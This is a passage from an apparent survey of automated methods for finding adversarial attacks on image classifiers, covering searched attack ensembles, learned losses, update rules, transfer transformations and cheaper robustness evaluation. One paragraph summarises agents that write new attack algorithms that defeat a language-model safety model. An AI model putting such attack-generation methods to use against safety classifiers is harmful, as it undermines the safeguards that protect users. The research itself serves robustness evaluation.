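In the main experiments, the search took between 1.6 and 21 times as long as running the attack it found. These ratios exceed the one-third overhead above because that comparison assumes that every attack, in both the search and the final ensemble, uses its full time limit. In practice, the search spends time on many slow candidates, while the final ensemble may be fast and skips images it has already broken.

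### Results on 24 defenses

Yao and colleagues compared the searched attacks with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 defenses, with ε at or near 4/255 for nine and 8/255 for the rest. They added BPDA to AutoAttack for defenses with non-differentiable layers and used AutoAttack's randomized version for randomized defenses.

On ten defenses, the search lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 points more than AutoAttack did. On the other 14, the result ranged from 0.68 points lower to 0.37 points higher. The table gives seven of the ten large gains and, for comparison, two adversarially trained models:

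| Defense | AutoAttack | Searched attack | First attack in the searched ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| A4, detector | 6.17% | 3.04% | FAB, untargeted |
| A5, input transformations | 22.30% | 12.14% | Auto-PGD, hinge |
| A8, k-winners-take-all | 19.82% | 11.11% | Auto-PGD, L1 |
| A9, k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 64.91% | 17.70% | NES, hinge |
| C21, JPEG and reverse sigmoid on an energy-based classifier | 15.27% | 5.24% | Auto-PGD, hinge |
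| C22, random rotation on an adversarially trained network | 49.53% | 41.99% | PGD, DLR |
| C23, random rotation on an energy-based classifier | 22.29% | 13.45% | Auto-PGD, L1 |
| B10, adversarial training | 62.80% | 62.79% | Auto-PGD, DLR |
| B12, adversarial training | 59.64% | 59.56% | Auto-PGD, hinge |

The other three large gains were on C15, C18 and C24, which experts have also attacked by hand. Two gains in the headline range came from runs with larger budgets. The 50.8-point gain on C15 required eight attacks instead of three, and the gain on A9 required a time limit of 30 seconds per image instead of one. With the standard settings, the gain was at least three points on nine defenses, and the largest was 38.1 points.

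C20 and C21 make good tests because Yao and colleagues built them by adding JPEG compression and a reverse sigmoid to models they had also tested separately. The energy-based classifier alone had 5.15% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding the two layers raised this to 15.27%, an apparent ten-point improvement, but under the searched attack accuracy was 5.24%, almost the same as for the classifier alone. On the adversarially trained network, the two layers raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.04% to 60.72%, and the searched attack brought it back to 60.04%.

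The same check is less reassuring for random rotation. The searched attack left C23 with 13.45% accuracy, eight percentage points above the energy-based classifier without rotation. Either the rotation gives some protection or the search didn't find a strong enough attack.

None of the attacks in the search space uses a detector's design. On a defense such as A4, the detector affects the search only through the score, because an image counts as broken only if the detector accepts it. Untargeted FAB did well there, but AutoAttack includes only the targeted version.

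### Why adversarially trained models barely moved

Five of the defenses, B10 to B14, were among the top models on RobustBench, and all used adversarial training. Their robust accuracy under the searched attacks differed from that under AutoAttack by between −0.08 and +0.02 points. Yao and colleagues say the differences are small partly because these defenses improve the training procedure without adding a new mechanism that an adaptive attack could exploit. The other reason they give is that the attacks that worked were all variations of Auto-PGD, which AutoAttack already contains, so doing better would require a technique outside the search space.

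Differences this small are mostly within the variation between searches. Yao and colleagues ran the whole search three times on 14 defenses, and the standard deviation was below 0.2 points on 11 of them. On B11, the attacks from the three searches left robust accuracy at 60.43%, 60.04% and 60.01%, compared with 60.04% for AutoAttack, so one search found a noticeably weaker attack. On B12, all three beat AutoAttack, with 59.22%, 59.32% and 59.56%. The main results use the weakest of these, 59.56%.

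CAA and AutoAE also lowered accuracy by only hundredths of a point on most models of this kind. Three quite different searches reached nearly the same figures, which suggests that known gradient attacks can't lower accuracy on these models much below AutoAttack's estimates. An unknown kind of attack could still be much stronger.

### Which parts of the search space mattered

Yao and colleagues tested parts of the system separately, mainly on the nine defenses A1 to A9. To measure the effect of the settings, they limited the search to FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and C&W and fixed the losses. Searching for good settings lowered robust accuracy by an average of 5.5 points compared with the best of the four attacks at default settings. On A6, the accuracy fell from 35.0% to 17.3%. The tuned versions of PGD typically took steps four times as large as the default and ran for more than 60 steps instead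 of 40.

In another test, Yao and colleagues allowed only untargeted cross-entropy and L1 losses on raw scores, and the average search score fell by three points. The full search seldom chose cross-entropy. Of the 24 ensembles it found with the standard settings, 22 begin with an attack whose loss the search could choose. Nine of these use hinge, six L1, five DLR and two cross-entropy. Yao and colleagues suggest that adversarial training with cross-entropy may make a model resistant to attacks with that loss but not to others. That can't be the whole explanation, because many of the 24 defenses didn't use adversarial training.

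The search method mattered less. Over 100 trials, the Tree of Parzen Estimators beat random search by 1.3 points on average, though by 8.0 points on A6. Yao and colleagues consider random search competitive, and it is simpler and can run all its trials at once.

The researchers also made the search space four times as large by adding eight useless attacks, which change the image at random, and four useless losses. On A1 to A8, average robust accuracy under the searched attack rose only from 9.96% to 10.30%, and running 96 trials instead of 64 brought it back to 9.97%. Halving the number of images in the first round gave 10.12%. AutoAttack left 12.87% on the same defenses, so the searched attack was clearly stronger even with half the first-round images.

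The system tolerates a poor search partly because it gets three chances to find a strong attack. The second and third attacks are often superfluous. When no candidate breaks any of the remaining sample images, the program chooses by the tie-breaking term and may add an attack as weak as FGSM. On C22, both later attacks were FGSM.

### What the search costs

For the 14 defenses where accuracy hardly changed, Yao and colleagues emphasize that the searched attacks typically ran about twice as fast as AutoAttack. On B10, the searched attack took 226 minutes and AutoAttack took 818, a published speed-up of 3.62 times. That figure leaves out the 761 minutes of search. Search and attack together took 987 minutes, 21% longer than AutoAttack.

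| Defense | AutoAttack (min) | Running the searched attack (min) | Search (min) | Search and run (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, adversarial training | 25 | 20 | 88 | 108 |
| B10 | 818 | 226 | 761 | 987 |
| B14, adversarial training | 671 | 429 | 691 | 1,120 |
| C21 | 261 | 79 | 746 | 825 |
| C23 | 114 | 374 | 1,023 | 1,397 |
| A9, limit of 1 second | 157 | 100 | 179 | 279 |
| A9, limit of 30 seconds | 157 | 2,280 | 1,548 | 3,828 |
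| All 24, standard settings | 6,534 | 3,885 | 11,504 | 15,389 |

Search and attack together took longer than AutoAttack on each of the 24 defenses. In total, they took about 256 hours on a single graphics card, compared with 109 for AutoAttack.

On B10, each run of the attack saves 592 minutes, so two runs make up for the time spent on the search. But most evaluators test a finished model once, and Yao and colleagues don't report whether an attack found for one defense works on another.

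The extra time is easier to justify on defenses like C21, where AutoAttack's result was ten points too high. The alternative there is an expert's time, which Yao and colleagues didn't measure. Some of the search time also looks avoidable. Each of the three attacks gets its own 64 trials, even if the first attack has already broken nearly everything the search space can break. The program could stop when a round finds no new adversarial examples.

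### How the time limit changed the result on A9

A9 combines adversarial training with k-winners-take-all, the defense whose discontinuities make gradients uninformative. With a limit of one second per image for each attack, the search returned three versions of Auto-PGD, which reduced robust accuracy to 63.56%, close to AutoAttack's 64.91%. With a limit of 30 seconds, it returned NES, which reduced robust accuracy to 17.70%. Running this attack took 38 hours, so Yao and colleagues didn't search for a second.

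NES was in the search space from the start. Its allowed settings require at least 20 steps of 400 samples each, or 8,000 samples per image, and permit up to 320,000. An attack that runs out of time gets the worst possible score, however many images it would have broken. An evaluator who relied on the one-second search would have overestimated A9's robustness by at least 46 points.

AutoAttack and the one-second search agreed, so the wrong figure would have seemed confirmed. An evaluator can check whether any slow attacks timed out during the search and, if so, rerun the search with a higher limit. NES also timed out on A1, where the limit was half a second.

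### Later work on the limits of the search

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their system has an incomplete search space, does not model how long attacks take, and does not learn from one defense to the next.

Because the score doesn't include running time, a slow attack that finishes within the time limit scores almost the same as a fast one that breaks the same images. The search can therefore waste hours on slow candidates when a fast one exists. CAA's penalty for steps and the running-time goal in *A³D* are two ways to discourage slow attacks.

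Another remedy is to make all trials take about the same time. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) searches over versions of a single gradient attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model. It combines three losses with different optimizers and step-size rules, giving 12 configurations. For each configuration, it uses Bayesian optimization to choose the settings over 32 trials, each running 200 steps on 128 images. Tuning one configuration took 263 seconds, of which 240 were spent running the attack. An evaluator can therefore closely predict the search time, which is about 53 minutes for all 12 configurations. But the search can't choose a query-based attack such as NES, the one that worked on A9.

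Mura and colleagues tested the best three configurations for each of nine CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 new images. The strongest of the three beat the better of two Auto-PGD versions on seven models, by 0.1 to 1.4 points. The search's top-ranked configuration, used alone, won on only four, tied on one and lost on four. It beat Auto-PGD on all three ImageNet models, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. Cross-entropy was not the top-ranked loss for any of the 12 models, which agrees with the earlier search.

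The published Adaptive AutoAttack algorithm filters its trials efficiently through successive halving and optimizes the attacks' settings with the Tree of Parzen Estimators, although Mura and colleagues also criticize it for doing neither. Their own search doesn't learn across defenses either, since it starts again for each model.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, do learn across defenses, but they learn only one part of the attack. They train a small recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps, to turn the loss gradient into the next change to the image. They repeatedly split four defenses into three for training and one for testing, so that the network learns updates that also work on a defense it wasn't adjusted to. They use the trained network on new defenses without further training.

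Across 12 CIFAR-10 defenses, this shared network left accuracy within 0.03 points of the accuracy left by separate networks trained for each defense. But there was little to gain on these models, where the attack left accuracy only 0.03 to 0.40 points lower than AutoAttack did. Part of this improvement came from an existing method for choosing better starting points. With the same starting points, the learned updates lowered accuracy by 0.05 to 0.18 points. Yang and colleagues tested only adversarially trained models. On a defense with masked gradients, their network would receive the same misleading gradients as PGD. Yao and colleagues had proposed learning from past searches which attacks, losses and network changes to try first on a new defense, but neither system does this.

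The incomplete search space is a more basic limit. In 2021, Yao and colleagues thought that fully automated methods could not yet invent truly new attacks. Language models that write code have since removed the need for a fixed list of parts. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether such models can break published defenses when given their code. Coding agents built for other benchmarks broke none of them. An agent designed for this task, which works through four sub-tasks in the order a human expert would, broke 18 of 24 defenses written as exercises but only nine of 51 in their original research code. These results are from March 2025, so they are weak evidence of what newer models can do.

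A year later, *Claudini* (2026) reported agents that write new attack algorithms against language models. An agent starts with more than 30 existing attacks and their results, writes a new one and tests it within a fixed compute budget. Each new attack joins the collection, so the search space grows. On harmful requests held back from the search, the best new attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time against a safety model, compared with at most 50% for the existing ones. New ideas were still rare, and most of them were ways for an attack to escape when it gets stuck.

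## Searching for one component: the loss, the update rule or the input transformation

Adaptive AutoAttack searches over whole attacks, but it picks its losses from a list of formulas that people wrote. Other groups have kept all but one part of the attack fixed and searched that part in much more detail: the loss, the update rule that proposes the next image, or the image transformations that help an attack on one model work on another.

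### Losses built from twelve operations

An evaluator would ideally maximize the 0-1 loss, which is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. This loss is flat except where it jumps between the two values, so gradient attacks have to use a substitute. *Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search* (Xia, Li and Li, 2021) introduces AutoLoss-AR, a system that automatically searches for a substitute.

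Each candidate formula is a tree of up to 25 levels. Its inputs are the logits p, the constants 0 and 1, and the correct label q, written as a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. Twelve operations combine them: addition, multiplication, negation, absolute value, inverse, square root, square, exponential, logarithm, maximum, sum and softmax, which turns logits into probabilities. The search uses genetic programming:

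1. Generate 100 random formulas.
2. Run ten steps of PGD with each formula on 1,000 images. The score is the share of images that the model misclassifies. A formula that produces invalid numbers scores zero.
3. Choose parents in tournaments of three, swap branches between some pairs of trees, and change others at random.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 50 generations.

One search can test about 5,000 formulas, which takes 5,000 × 1,000 × 10 = 50 million gradient evaluations. The gradient attacks in AutoAttack take at most 19 million steps on 10,000 images.

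Xia and colleagues searched for loss formulas on ten adversarially trained models and then ran 100 steps of PGD with the best formulas on the full test sets. On every model, robust accuracy was 0.2 to 1.6 points lower than with the best of cross-entropy, Carlini–Wagner and DLR. It was 0.7 to 5.5 points lower than with cross-entropy alone and 0.2 to 3.3 points lower than with untargeted DLR alone. However, a single search often fails. Of 90 searches, 15 on each of six models, 25 found no loss that beat the hand-designed ones, including seven of the 15 on one model.

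The losses carried over well to other adversarially trained models. The team simplified the best ones into five formulas and tested them on seven new models, using two versions of PGD and ε values of 8/255, 10/255 and 12/255. In 207 of the 210 tests, the formulas lowered accuracy more than the best hand-designed loss did. The three exceptions all came from one model at 12/255. An evaluator can therefore use these formulas without repeating the search.

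One of the five is

exp( −max softmax( p + 2 · softmax(5p) ) ).

Suppose the logits are 10, 8 and 5. The inner softmax gives nearly all its weight to the leading class, so the sum is about 12, 8 and 5. The outer softmax then gives that class a probability of 0.98, and the loss is e^(−0.98) = 0.37. If the attack changes the logits to 9, 9 and 5, the two leading classes each have a probability of 0.50, and the loss rises to 0.61.

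The correct label doesn't appear in this formula or in two of the other four. Maximizing the formula lowers the model's confidence in its top-ranked class. This works while the model classifies the image correctly, but it doesn't move the image far past the decision boundary once the model is wrong. That is enough to fool a deterministic model, but the formula may be a poor choice for attacking a randomized one, as FAB is.

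The formulas probably also share cross-entropy's main weakness. All five apply softmax to the logits, and the hand-designed probability margin loss also uses probabilities. On a model with very large logits, the loss above stays at e^(−1) and its gradient vanishes. The search could not penalize this because the study used only adversarially trained models.

The baselines did not include AutoAttack's targeted losses. On the new model trained with extra unlabeled data, accuracy was 60.60% under the best hand-designed loss in the comparison, 59.80% to 59.98% under the searched losses, and 59.53% under AutoAttack. The searched losses close more than half of the gap between the best hand-designed loss and AutoAttack with only 100 gradient evaluations per image, but they don't lower the best known figure.

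Xia and colleagues plotted the losses around individual images to explain the improvement. In some plots the searched loss followed the 0-1 loss more closely, and in others it was easier to maximize. They chose images on which the searched loss had succeeded and the hand-designed one had failed, so the plots illustrate the explanation but don't test it.

### Update rules for attacks that see only the label

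*AutoDA* (Fu, Dong and colleagues, 2022) searches for the update rule of an attack that has access only to the model's predicted label. Such an attack can start from an image that the model already misclassifies and move toward the original. At each step, a function takes the current image, the original and random noise, and proposes the next image. The attack accepts that image only if the model still misclassifies it. AutoDA keeps this loop fixed and searches for the function.

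The candidates are short programs without loops, written in a language of ten scalar and vector operations. The language is large enough to express the rule of the Boundary Attack, a hand-designed method from 2018. AutoDA generates programs at random, with a preference for those that have few unused statements, and supplies the distance and direction between the two images ready-made. Two tests then remove bad programs before they use any queries:

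- The inputs check requires a program to use the current image, the original and the noise.
- The distance test requires the proposed image to be closer to the original than the current one is.

Of about 125 billion programs, 45.475% failed the inputs check and 54.497% failed the distance test, leaving 0.028%, or about 35 million. AutoDA ran these against a small classifier that separates only two CIFAR-10 classes and can process more than 60,000 images per second on one graphics card. It ran each program for 100 steps and the best in each batch for 10,000. The score was the final distance from the original image divided by the starting distance.

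Fu and colleagues repeated the search 50 times with 500 million queries each. At the stated speed, one search takes at most 2.3 hours and all 50 take less than five days. The best score from each search averaged 0.01797, with a standard deviation of 0.00043, so one or two searches would probably have found a rule almost as good as the best of all 50.

The two best programs have 10 and 13 statements. On four larger CIFAR-10 models, they were much stronger than the Boundary Attack. They also approached the original image faster than the other hand-designed attacks for about the first 7,000 queries. After that, one of those attacks, Sign-OPT, found slightly smaller changes to the image. The programs remained competitive on adversarially trained models and on ImageNet, although the search had used only a two-class toy problem. This is probably because the rule uses only the relation between two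 images and some noise, and nothing specific to a model.

Fu and colleagues take the similar results as a sign that expert-designed attacks are nearly optimal within the search space. This is hard to accept for the Boundary Attack, which is in the space but performed clearly worse. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, the stronger hand-designed attacks, estimate gradients from repeated queries. A loop-free program that receives one noise sample per step can't do that, so these attacks seem to lie outside the space.

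*L-AutoDA* (2024) later searched for the same function, but used a language model to write candidate programs and evolution to improve a population of them.

A narrower approach is to keep a known algorithm and tune its settings. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026) does this with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm. The tuned version usually draws 23 candidate changes to the input from a normal distribution, favors the smallest ones that fool the model, and fits the next distribution to them. A configuration program chose the settings, scoring them on the size of the change over the whole run, not just at the end.

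The tuned attack had the best average performance of five attacks across ImageNet and CIFAR-100 networks. On ImageNet it took 25 seconds, compared with 75 for the next fastest attack on a graphics card. These results aren't due to tuning alone, because Duwe and colleagues also designed a new starting phase and a way to skip queries that allows 80% more generations. They didn't compare the attack with AutoDA's programs.

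### Transformations for attacks on an unseen model

An attacker who can't query the target at all has to work on a substitute model, or surrogate, and plain gradient attacks transfer badly from one model to another. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran ten gradient steps on a ResNet-50 network with ε = 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 limit. ResNet-50 misclassified 99.6% of the resulting images, but a vision transformer, which has a very different design, misclassified only 7.5%.

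*Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021) compares this to a network that overfits its training data and fails on new data. Data augmentation helps in both cases. At each step, the attacker makes several changed copies of the image, computes the gradient for each and averages them:

ḡ = (1/L) Σ ∇L( f( φₗ(x) ) ), summed over L random transformations φₗ.

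A resized or rotated copy makes the surrogate rely on somewhat different features, as another model might. Mixing in a small amount of an image from another class has a similar effect. Averaging the gradients over the copies tends to cancel directions that work for only one copy and keep those that work for most. The calculation is the same as in EOT, except that the attacker supplies the randomness.

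*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) sorts input transformation methods into those that rescale the image, mix it with others, change blocks of it separately, or learn which transformations to use. Learning the choice is appealing because some combinations destroy information the attack needs, and the best choice varies between images and steps. A ten-step attack that applies one of five operations at each step has 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible sequences.

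Learning to Transform (L2T), which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability*, learns during the attack. Its pool has ten kinds of operation, including rotation, resizing, masking, block shuffling and mixing, with ten settings each. Every operation has a probability of being drawn. Each step then works as follows:

1. Draw ten transformations, each made of two operations in a row.
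2. Average the gradients over the ten transformed copies and update the image.
3. Apply the transformations to the new image and measure the surrogate's loss on each copy.
4. Raise the probabilities of the drawn operations, with larger increases where the loss was higher.

If a transformation combines operations a and b and has probability p_a · p_b, the update for p_a is proportional to the loss times p_b. L2T needs no training beforehand and takes 10 × 10 = 100 gradient evaluations per image, plus the forward passes in step 3. It starts again on every image, so it produces no policy to reuse on a new defense, though the finished images can be reused.

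ATTA, an older method with nearly the opposite aim, trains a network to find the transformation that best removes the adversarial change, then looks for changes that survive that transformation.

With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, L2T's images fooled ten models, including the surrogate, 90.0% of the time on average. The best fixed method was BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image. It reached 83.0% with twice as many copies per step. When Zhu and colleagues limited L2T to one operation per transformation, its average fell to 82.6%, no better than BSR. L2T's advantage over fixed methods therefore depends on combining operations.

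The contribution of the learned probabilities is less clear. Choosing transformations at random gave 52.35%, which Zhu and colleagues take as evidence for learning. But the same attack reached 54.3% without any transformation and 69.6% with simple random resizing and padding. Random choice did worse than no transformation, so it looks like a weak control, perhaps because it averaged fewer copies. L2T also has little to learn from, since ten steps provide 200 draws from a pool of 100 operations.

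Wang and colleagues tested 19 transformation methods under one setting, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table gives the average share of images that the models misclassified, for all 13 models and for the five with defenses.

| Method | Choice of transformations | All 13 models | Five defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | none | 38.3% | 31.5% |
| ATTA | trained network | 40.2% | 32.1% |
| DEM | fixed set of resizings | 68.1% | 50.2% |
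| AITL | trained network, for each image | 68.1% | 53.6% |
| BSR | random block shuffling and rotation | 74.0% | 54.3% |
| DeCoWA | random elastic warping | 74.4% | 60.5% |
| L2T | learned at each step | 76.4% | 59.2% |
| OPS | many operators with random perturbations | 91.2% | 82.0% |

In this benchmark, L2T's lead over BSR shrinks from 7.0 points to 2.4. Against the defenses, DeCoWA, which uses hand-designed warping, does slightly better than L2T. AITL needs three trained networks and only ties with DEM, which averages over a few resized copies. OPS leads by a wide margin. Part of its lead may come from more computation, because the benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the number of copies per step. Wang and colleagues found that several newer methods fail to beat older ones, and they blame unfair comparisons in the original papers.

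Newer papers have kept adding transformations by hand. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) stretches and shrinks parts of the image, and *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) uses changes of perspective. L2T's pool could include such operations, but these comparisons don't test whether learning would then improve much on a good random mix.

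Even good transfer attacks reveal little about adversarially trained models. In the benchmark, one such model misclassified 39.7% of the images from the plain gradient attack and 48.6% of those from L2T. Several other weak attacks scored close to 40%, so the model probably misclassifies most of the images behind that 40% without any attack. An evaluator who has the defense's gradients would normally attack with them and use a transfer attack mainly as another black-box check for gradient masking.

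## Getting the same estimate with less computation

On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, even long searches usually lower the robust accuracy estimate to less than 0.2 points below AutoAttack's. Several groups have therefore aimed instead to match AutoAttack's estimate with much less computation.

### Where the computation goes

An attack can stop as soon as it breaks an image, but otherwise it runs for all its allowed steps. Nearly all the computation therefore goes to images it never breaks. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on each of the 50,000 ImageNet test images. On one robust model, PGD broke about 9,700 images, half of them within three steps. It failed on about 29,100 others, which took 99.9% of the 29.1 million steps.

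AutoAttack's cascade has the same problem, because an image that survives goes through all four attacks. This takes 1,900 backward and 7,827 forward passes through the network per image, according to *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024). On a CIFAR-10 model with 65.88% robust accuracy, AutoAttack made 12.9 million backward passes in total. The 6,588 surviving images accounted for 12.5 million of them (6,588 × 1,900), or 97%.

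The simplest way to save computation is to run fewer attack steps on every image. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40. Its accuracies are about 0.5 points above those on the RobustBench leaderboard, a larger error than most of the gains from automated search. The paper tests all its models the same way, but a weaker test can still change how models compare. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) uses quantities from a shallow evaluation to study how these comparisons change as the attack budget grows.

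### Stopping PGD when it goes in circles

Doldo and colleagues save steps without changing the result. Suppose an attack uses a step size of 2 and may raise a pixel value to at most 108, but the loss is highest at 107. At 108 the gradient is negative, so the pixel moves to 106. There the gradient is positive, so it moves back to 108, and the cycle repeats. On images that PGD can't break, all the pixels often end up in such a cycle together.

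With a fixed step size and no momentum, PGD's next step depends only on the current image. If it returns to an earlier image, it will repeat the same path, and no image on that path fooled the model. The program therefore stores a short numerical fingerprint of each image and stops when a fingerprint recurs.

This saved about 90% or more of the steps on eight of 12 models, 42% and 46% on two, and less than 2% on the other two. The running time fell by nearly as much in most cases. The method doesn't work for Auto-PGD, which uses momentum and changes its step size, or for randomized defenses, whose gradients at the same point differ on every visit.

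The result is also only as good as plain PGD's. On four of the five ImageNet models, it was within one point of the leaderboard figure, but on CIFAR-100 the gap was as large as seven points. Doldo and colleagues argue that PGD is often stronger than Auto-PGD anyway, and report a lead of 7 to 11 points on four of seven models. That lead probably comes from the set-up. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports differences of at most 0.4 points between the two attacks when both were run with cross-entropy on 29 models.

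### Adaptive Auto Attack: better starting points

*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* introduced Adaptive Auto Attack in 2022. The method runs one gradient attack with many restarts, and uses the results of early restarts to choose where later ones begin and which images to stop attacking. Yao and colleagues' similarly named Adaptive AutoAttack is a different method, which searches for an attack.

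Its starting points build on an older method called output diversified initialization, which works as follows:

1. Draw a random direction w, with one number between −1 and 1 for each class.
2. For a few steps, move the image so as to raise w₁z₁ + … + w_C z_C, where z₁ to z_C are the model's logits.
3. Run PGD from the resulting image.

A negative number for a class means the first few steps are meant to lower its logit. Random directions give more varied starting points than random pixel noise does, but they don't depend on the model.

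Adaptive Auto Attack uses random directions in the first round and records those that led to successful attacks. It then adds up the recorded directions and finds the sign of each class's total. In later rounds, it draws the correct class's number from a range that mostly shares the sign of that class's total, for example between −0.5 and 0.1 if the total was negative. It sets one randomly chosen wrong class to 0.8 or −0.8, matching the sign of that class's total, and leaves the other classes random.

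The useful directions differ from model to model. On eight of 12 CIFAR-10 defenses, they lowered the correct class's score and raised the score of the wrong class that the attack eventually produced, as expected. On three others, they raised both scores. On the last, Regularization, they raised the correct class's score and lowered the wrong one's, so the attack worked best when it first moved away from misclassification. Ye Liu and colleagues, who designed the method, suspect gradient masking in the last four defenses.

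An experiment with 150 steps per image supports this. On seven ordinary defenses, the learned directions lowered robust accuracy by 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points more than random ones. On four defenses with suspected masking, the difference was 0.39 to 2.51 points. It was largest on Interpolation, where accuracy was 42.52% with random directions, 40.01% with learned ones, and 55.47% with the learned ones reversed.

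### Dropping the images least likely to fall

The other half of the method decides which images to keep attacking. Suppose an evaluator has 100,000 attack steps for 1,000 images. An equal split gives each image 100 steps. If the evaluator knew in advance that the attack would fail on 600 images, the other 400 could have 250 steps each. In practice, the program has to attack every image for a while to find out. If it spends 25 steps on each image and then drops those 600, the remaining 75,000 steps give the other 400 about 187 more each.

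At the start of each restart, Adaptive Auto Attack sorts the unbroken images by loss, here the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit, and drops those with the lowest loss. It drops none at first, then 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and finally 97%. The number of steps per restart rises from 25 to 50 for the images that remain.

The share rises slowly because the loss early in an attack is a poor guide to which images will eventually be misclassified. Ye Liu and colleagues first ran a 2,000-step attack on five models to identify these images, then repeated the attack and tracked their losses. After 100 steps, the images ranked only in the top 60% by loss. Later they ranked in the top 5% or higher, so the program can drop most of the other images at that point with little risk. The successive halving in Yao and colleagues' search drops weak attacks in a similar way.

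If the evaluator drops some images from the attack but counts them as robust, the result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy. An image counts as broken only if the attack produces an adversarial example for it, so giving up on an image can only make the estimate too high. Leaving the dropped images out of the total could make it too low. Suppose a model classifies all 1,000 images correctly, the program drops 600, and the attack breaks 100 of the other 400. Robust accuracy is at most 900/1,000 = 90%. Leaving out the 600 would give 300/400 = 75%, which could be far below the true value.

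However, the label of any single dropped image is less reliable, because the image may have survived only the first few restarts. These results are therefore a poor basis for studying which images are robust.

### Results on 47 defenses

Ye Liu and colleagues compared the method with AutoAttack on 35 CIFAR-10 and 12 CIFAR-100 defenses. The method gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on every defense, by 0.1 points on average. It needed 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes. The headline figure of a tenth of the iterations comes from the forward passes.

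The savings were smaller on harder cases. On Interpolation and two other defenses that probably mask their gradients, it used about 2.7 times fewer forward passes and 1.5 times fewer backward passes. On three ImageNet models, it used 5.2 to 5.7 times fewer forward passes and 2.7 to 2.9 times fewer backward passes.

Much of the gain comes from the learned starting directions. With 500 steps per image, plain PGD left one adversarially trained model with 60.65% accuracy. Adding the learned directions lowered this to 59.61%, and also dropping images lowered it to 59.51%. On Feature Scatter, a defense with suspected masking, the learned directions lowered accuracy from 52.98% to 38.08%, and dropping images lowered it further to 36.72%.

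The method also won Alibaba and Tsinghua University's 2021 competition for white-box attacks on defenses, ahead of 1,680 other teams. The entries ran on the organizers' platform, so the win is better evidence than a comparison by the designers alone. Its final score was an average misclassification rate of 51.10%.

### The Probability Margin Attack

Xie and colleagues save computation by making a single attack strong enough to stand in for an ensemble. Their Probability Margin Attack, or PMA, maximizes the loss

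L = p_max − p_y,

where p_y is the probability of the correct class and p_max the highest probability among the wrong ones. The gradient of a probability p is p times the gradient of log p, so

∇L = p_y · ∇(−log p_y) + p_max · ∇(log p_max).

The first term is the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy, which lowers the correct class's logit. The second is the gradient of a targeted loss, which raises the logit of the leading wrong class. If both weights were 1, the sum would be the gradient of the Carlini–Wagner loss, z_max − z_y.

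The weights change during the attack. If the logits are 10, 8 and 5 and the first class is correct, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the attack mainly lowers the correct class's score and leaves open which wrong class will replace it. If the logits reach 9, 9 and 5, both weights are 0.50, and the attack concentrates on the leading wrong class. If the model is so confident that p_y rounds to 1, the whole gradient vanishes, as it does with cross-entropy.

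PMA uses a two-stage scheme from an earlier attack called Margin Decomposition. The first 25 of its 100 steps use only one term of the loss, either raising p_max or lowering p_y. The other 75 steps use the full loss. Each stage starts with a step size of 2ε and shrinks it to nearly zero. Xie and colleagues planned to alternate between the two terms from one restart to the next, but with 100 steps in total, a single run beat two or five shorter ones, so the standard version uses only one of the terms.

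The tests of PMA covered 29 leading RobustBench models: ten for CIFAR-10, eight for CIFAR-100 and 11 for ImageNet. In plain PGD, the new loss lowered robust accuracy by 0.03 to 1.56 points more than the best of cross-entropy, DLR and Carlini–Wagner, with the largest gains on ImageNet. The two-stage scheme lowered it by another 0.5 to 1.1 points. PMA's median gain over Margin Decomposition, which already has the two stages, was only 0.09 points.

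PMA's estimates nearly match AutoAttack's. PMA gave a lower estimate on two of the 29 models, the same on one, and a higher one on 26, by 0.01 to 0.37 points. The median difference was 0.10 points. On one ImageNet model, PMA took 718 seconds on a single graphics card, about 3% of AutoAttack's 22,328 seconds.

### Two ensembles around PMA

To close the remaining gap, Xie and colleagues tested PMA paired with each of 16 other attacks on the ten CIFAR-10 models. The best partner was Auto-PGD aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. This pair, called PMA+, gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all ten of those models and on all 19 others, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in a quarter of the time.

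They also ran all 17 attacks as a cascade on the CIFAR-10 models. On nine of the ten models, this lowered accuracy by 0.07 to 0.18 points compared with AutoAttack. On the tenth, a defense called Mixing, accuracy was 68.06% under AutoAttack, 67.91% under PMA+ and 67.07% under the cascade. Using only PMA+ would therefore overestimate this model's robustness by at least 0.84 points.

Xie and colleagues also report that PMA beats Adaptive Auto Attack on seven models when each attack is limited to 100 steps. Adaptive Auto Attack normally uses more than three times as many steps on a CIFAR-10 image that survives, so this limit leaves little room for it to apply what it has learned. On one of these models, they report a robust accuracy of 71.27% under Adaptive Auto Attack and 65.95% under PMA. Ye Liu and colleagues had reached 65.78% on the same model using Adaptive Auto Attack with its usual settings.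 Xie and colleagues also list 71.27% for Mixing, so the figure for Adaptive Auto Attack may be a copying error.

### A test on a million images

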